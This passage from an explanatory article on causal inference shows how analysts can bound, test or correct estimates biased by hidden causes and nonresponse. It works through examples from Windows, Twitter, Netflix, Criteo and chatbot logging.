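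The strongest recorded confounder of general performance was how long the device had been in use. The Twitter researchers had no measure of recent activity, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies and fits Horta Ribeiro's criticism. Their simpler models are a less likely explanation, because linear regression worked on the trimmed Windows data.

### Bounds that allow for silent users

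When an analyst can't correct an estimate, it may still be possible to say how far off it could be. Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's 100 users answer a survey and 7 of them are satisfied. If none of the 90 silent users is satisfied, overall satisfaction is 7%. If all of them are, it is 97%. With r as the response rate and s as the share of responders who are satisfied, the worst-case bounds are:

lowest = r × s

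highest = r × s + (1 − r)

These bounds assume only that the responders answered truthfully. The distance between them equals the share of silent users. Surveying 1,000 people with the same response rate would leave it at 90 points, but persuading 60% to answer would cut it to 40. (The bounds describe the people surveyed, so a claim about other users needs a margin for sampling error as well.)

The analyst can narrow the range by making an assumption about the silent users. If their satisfaction is within 20 percentage points of the responders' 70%, then between 50% and 90% of them are satisfied, which is 45 to 81 people. Adding the 7 satisfied responders puts overall satisfaction between 52% and 88%. The analyst needs a reason for choosing 20 points, and a follow-up survey of randomly chosen silent users could provide one if most of them answered.

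### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The analyst can also use sensitivity analysis, which means working backwards from a conclusion to find how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn it. Most of the 100 users are satisfied unless the silent ones are more than about 22 points less satisfied than the responders, which would mean that satisfied users were more than 2.3 times as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. The data can't show whether such a cause exists or how strong it is, but people who know the platform can often judge whether a given strength is plausible.

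For the Windows feature, Young and Dillon used a general formula that limits the possible error:

error ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y measures how much of the outcome's unexplained variation the hidden cause would account for, and C_D measures how much it would improve predictions of who has the feature. ρ is the correlation between the hidden cause's effects on the outcome and on the feature, which they set at 0.5, and S is a scale calculated from the data. They then calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reduce each estimated effect to zero.

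| | General performance | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variation that the hidden cause would have to account for | 1.3% | 74.8% |
| What the analysis suggests | Fragile | Robust |
| Comparison with the experiment | Matched | 11 points too large |

The correct estimate looked fragile in the analysis, and the biased one looked robust. The correct estimate, for general performance, was only about 0.03 standard deviations, so even a weak hidden cause could have reduced it to zero. The biased estimate, for the targeted outcome, was so large that hardly anything could have reduced it to zero, but a hidden cause could still make it 11 points too large.

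The right value to test against is often the smallest effect that would justify the feature, rather than zero. If the feature is justified only when it lowers the outcome by at least 50 points, the analyst should ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reduce the estimate from 54 to 50. Assuming that a hidden cause is no stronger than the recorded ones is also risky. A hidden cause as strong as device use was for general performance would have moved the estimate for the targeted outcome by only about a point, so whatever was missing was probably much stronger.

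### Modelling the hidden cause

A selection model developed by the economist James Heckman gives a single estimate instead of a range, but it requires more assumptions. It describes who responds as well as what they answer:

a person responds if c + u > 0

rating = overall average + v

The number c depends on recorded features and on how hard the platform tries to get an answer. The person's hidden willingness to respond is u, and v stands for everything unrecorded that affects the rating. If more willing people are also happier, the responders' average is too high. The model assumes that u and v together follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve in two dimensions. The error in the responders' average is then:

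error = k × φ(c) / Φ(c)

Here k measures how strongly willingness to respond and ratings are related, φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and Φ(c) is the response rate. The ratio φ(c)/Φ(c) is about 1.75 when 10% of people respond and 0.80 when 50% do, and it falls toward zero as the response rate approaches 100%.

Suppose a platform sends a reminder to a random half of its users. Without the reminder, 10% respond and their ratings average 4.4 stars. With it, 50% respond and the average is 4.0. The average fell by 0.4 while the fraction fell by 0.96, to 0.80, so k is about 0.42. The estimate for all users is therefore 4.0 − 0.42 × 0.80, or about 3.7 stars.

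The 3.7-star estimate extrapolates to a response rate of 100%. It assumes that the reminder changes who answers but not what they say, and that the bell curve is a fair description. For the users who got the reminder, the worst-case bounds run from 2.5 to 4.5 stars, so the estimate's precision comes from these assumptions. Without something like the random reminder, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve, which is a poor basis for star ratings because they have a fixed maximum and often cluster there.

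*The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) instead reconstructs the hidden cause from the list of items each user has seen. If a taste for horror leads someone to watch many horror films, the viewing record shows that taste even though the data has no column for it. In the paper's tests, the method predicted ratings better than the alternatives and was less sensitive to hidden causes. The method depends on the hidden cause affecting many items, since a friend's praise for a single film leaves no pattern to find.

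### Using chance variation as an instrument

An instrument changes what people receive, has no connection with the hidden cause, and affects the outcome in no other way. The analyst divides one difference by another:

effect = difference in outcome / difference in the share who received the treatment

Milli and colleagues used random assignment in this way to get their true effects. Suppose people who were offered a feature spent an average of 1.8 minutes longer on Twitter than the control group, and 90% of them kept it. The feature's average effect on those who kept it would be 1.8/0.9 = 2 minutes. The calculation assumes that people who switched the feature off behaved as though they had never had it.

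Chance variation in ranking can serve as an instrument for an item's position. Suppose a ranking experiment puts a product in the top slot for 60% of one random group and 40% of another, and 5.0% of the first group and 4.6% of the second buy it. The top slot raises the purchase rate by 0.4/0.2 = 2 percentage points for visits where the experiment changed the slot. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) describes earlier work that combined several ranking experiments to estimate the effect of position. The estimate will be wrong if the experiment also changes the rest of the page, for instance by placing weaker rivals next to the product. If the experiment hardly changes the product's position, the analyst divides by a very small number, which magnifies any error.

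An experiment on recommendations doesn't automatically provide such an instrument. On the platform for short-term jobs studied in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), people were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark an item as a favourite in slot 16 than in slot 1. The experiment varied which items appeared but not their order, so this gap mixes the effect of the slot with differences between the items.

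Athey and colleagues propose a way to use the randomness already in recommenders and chatbots, without a planned experiment. For each display, the system logs one item it could have shown instead and how likely that item was relative to the one shown. A hidden cause may influence which two items were candidates and how likely each was, but the system then chose between them at random with known odds.

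Suppose a chatbot chooses a friendly or a plain answer for each of 200 visitors, and nobody records why the visitors came.

| Visitors | Chance of a friendly answer | Continued after a friendly answer | Continued after a plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeking advice | 80% | 48 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| 100 doing homework | 20% | 6 of 20 | 16 of 80 |

In the raw log, 54% of visitors continued after a friendly answer and 26% after a plain one, a gap of 28 points. Weighting each visitor who continued by 1 divided by the logged probability of the answer they got changes these figures to 45% and 35%. The gap falls to 10 points, which is the true effect in both groups, and the analyst doesn't need to know which visitors were doing homework.

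The result applies to friendly answers as the chatbot writes them, including any differences in length or content that come with the friendliness. The method requires logging that few systems do by default, and generating a second answer doubles the computation for each logged case. The method doesn't help when people choose whether to report the outcome, because only the system's choice was random.

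When a platform can't log such odds, it can assume that its recommendations vary by chance among similar users and then test that assumption. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, using records from two million Netflix users. They assumed that, after accounting for the features available to the recommender, no hidden cause affected both recommendations and viewing. Netflix then ran an experiment that randomly made some categories more prominent and others less prominent. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. The assumption is easier to defend here than on Twitter, because a company can find out what its recommender used but not why its users changed their settings.

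### Good decisions from a biased estimate

A company that can afford to show an ad to only a tenth of its customers needs to know which customers the ad would influence most, but may not need to know by how much. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, argue that a biased model can make such decisions as well as an unbiased one, or better.

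Suppose an ad is worth showing if it raises the chance of a purchase by more than 1 percentage point, and its true effect on some customers is 3 points. An estimate of 5 points leads to the same decision as an estimate of 3, and random error is less likely to push it below 1. An estimate of 2 points also leads to the right decision but leaves less room for random error. A model whose estimates average 0.5 points will lead to the wrong decision for these customers however much data it has.

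If random errors follow a bell curve, the biased model makes fewer wrong decisions about these customers when:

(true effect − average biased estimate) / (true effect − threshold) < 1 − (biased model's random error / unbiased model's random error)

When the biased estimates average 2, the left side is 1/2, so the biased model does better if its random error is less than half that of the unbiased model. This condition is realistic because ordinary logs are usually far larger than experiments.

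The argument held in a test with data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown ads at random to millions of people. The ads raised visits to a website by 1.03 percentage points. Fernández-Loría and Provost created a bias by removing the people shown ads who seemed least likely to visit and the people not shown ads who seemed most likely to, then hiding the feature they had used. The apparent effect rose to 4.08 points. A model trained on 6.3 million of these biased records was still generally better at choosing whom to show ads than a model trained on 50,000 unbiased ones, except when the company would target only a small fraction of people. The result comes from a bias that the researchers designed, and the biased model had more than a hundred times as much data.

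The argument fails when the bias pushes estimates across the threshold. Suppose a shop sends discounts to customers who are about to leave. Of these customers, 50% would stay without a discount and 60% stay with one. If 60% of the other customers stay without a discount, the discount seems to have no effect, and a shop that trusted this comparison would stop sending it. Fernández-Loría and Provost simulated a bias that exactly cancelled the average effect across 7,700 datasets. With equal amounts of data, the biased model did at least as well as the unbiased one in only 1.2% of them. The Twitter estimates would have failed in the same way, because anyone who used them to decide whether personalisation increased the time people spent on the site would have been wrong all three times.

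The Windows study shows that a biased sample can rank groups correctly even when its estimates are unreliable. Young and Dillon divided devices into groups by how strongly the feature affected the targeted outcome. The biased sample put the groups in the same order as the experiment, so Microsoft could have used it to decide which devices should get the feature first. But the largest fall in any group was 46 points in the experiment and 56 in the biased sample. If the feature were worthwhile only for falls above 50 points, Microsoft would have approved it for a group that didn't qualify if it had relied on the biased estimates.

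Without an experiment, an analyst can look for signs that the ranking is unreliable. Under the simplifying assumptions of Fernández-Loría and Provost, the ranking stays correct if the people most likely to get the treatment also benefit most from it and would do better than others without it, provided that most people in every group get it. If the people who benefit most would instead do worse than others without the treatment, the ranking stays correct when most people in every group don't get it. The analyst can check these patterns only in the recorded features and has to hope that the unrecorded cause follows the same pattern. A failed check is a good reason to reject the model, but the ranking may still be wrong if the model passes.

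Even an experiment too small to train a good model gives a much better check. The analyst ranks the people in the experiment by the biased model's estimates, takes the top 30%, and compares those who got the treatment with those who didn't. The analyst then does the same for the model trained on the experiment, using people left out of its training, to see which model's top 30% benefits more.

A larger experiment is worthwhile only if the later improvement in decisions outweighs the losses from treating people at random while it runs. In the simulations where an experiment improved decisions but caused such losses, and the bias was 50% in either direction, an experiment on 4,000 people typically produced a net gain only if the company had about 120,000 further decisions to make.
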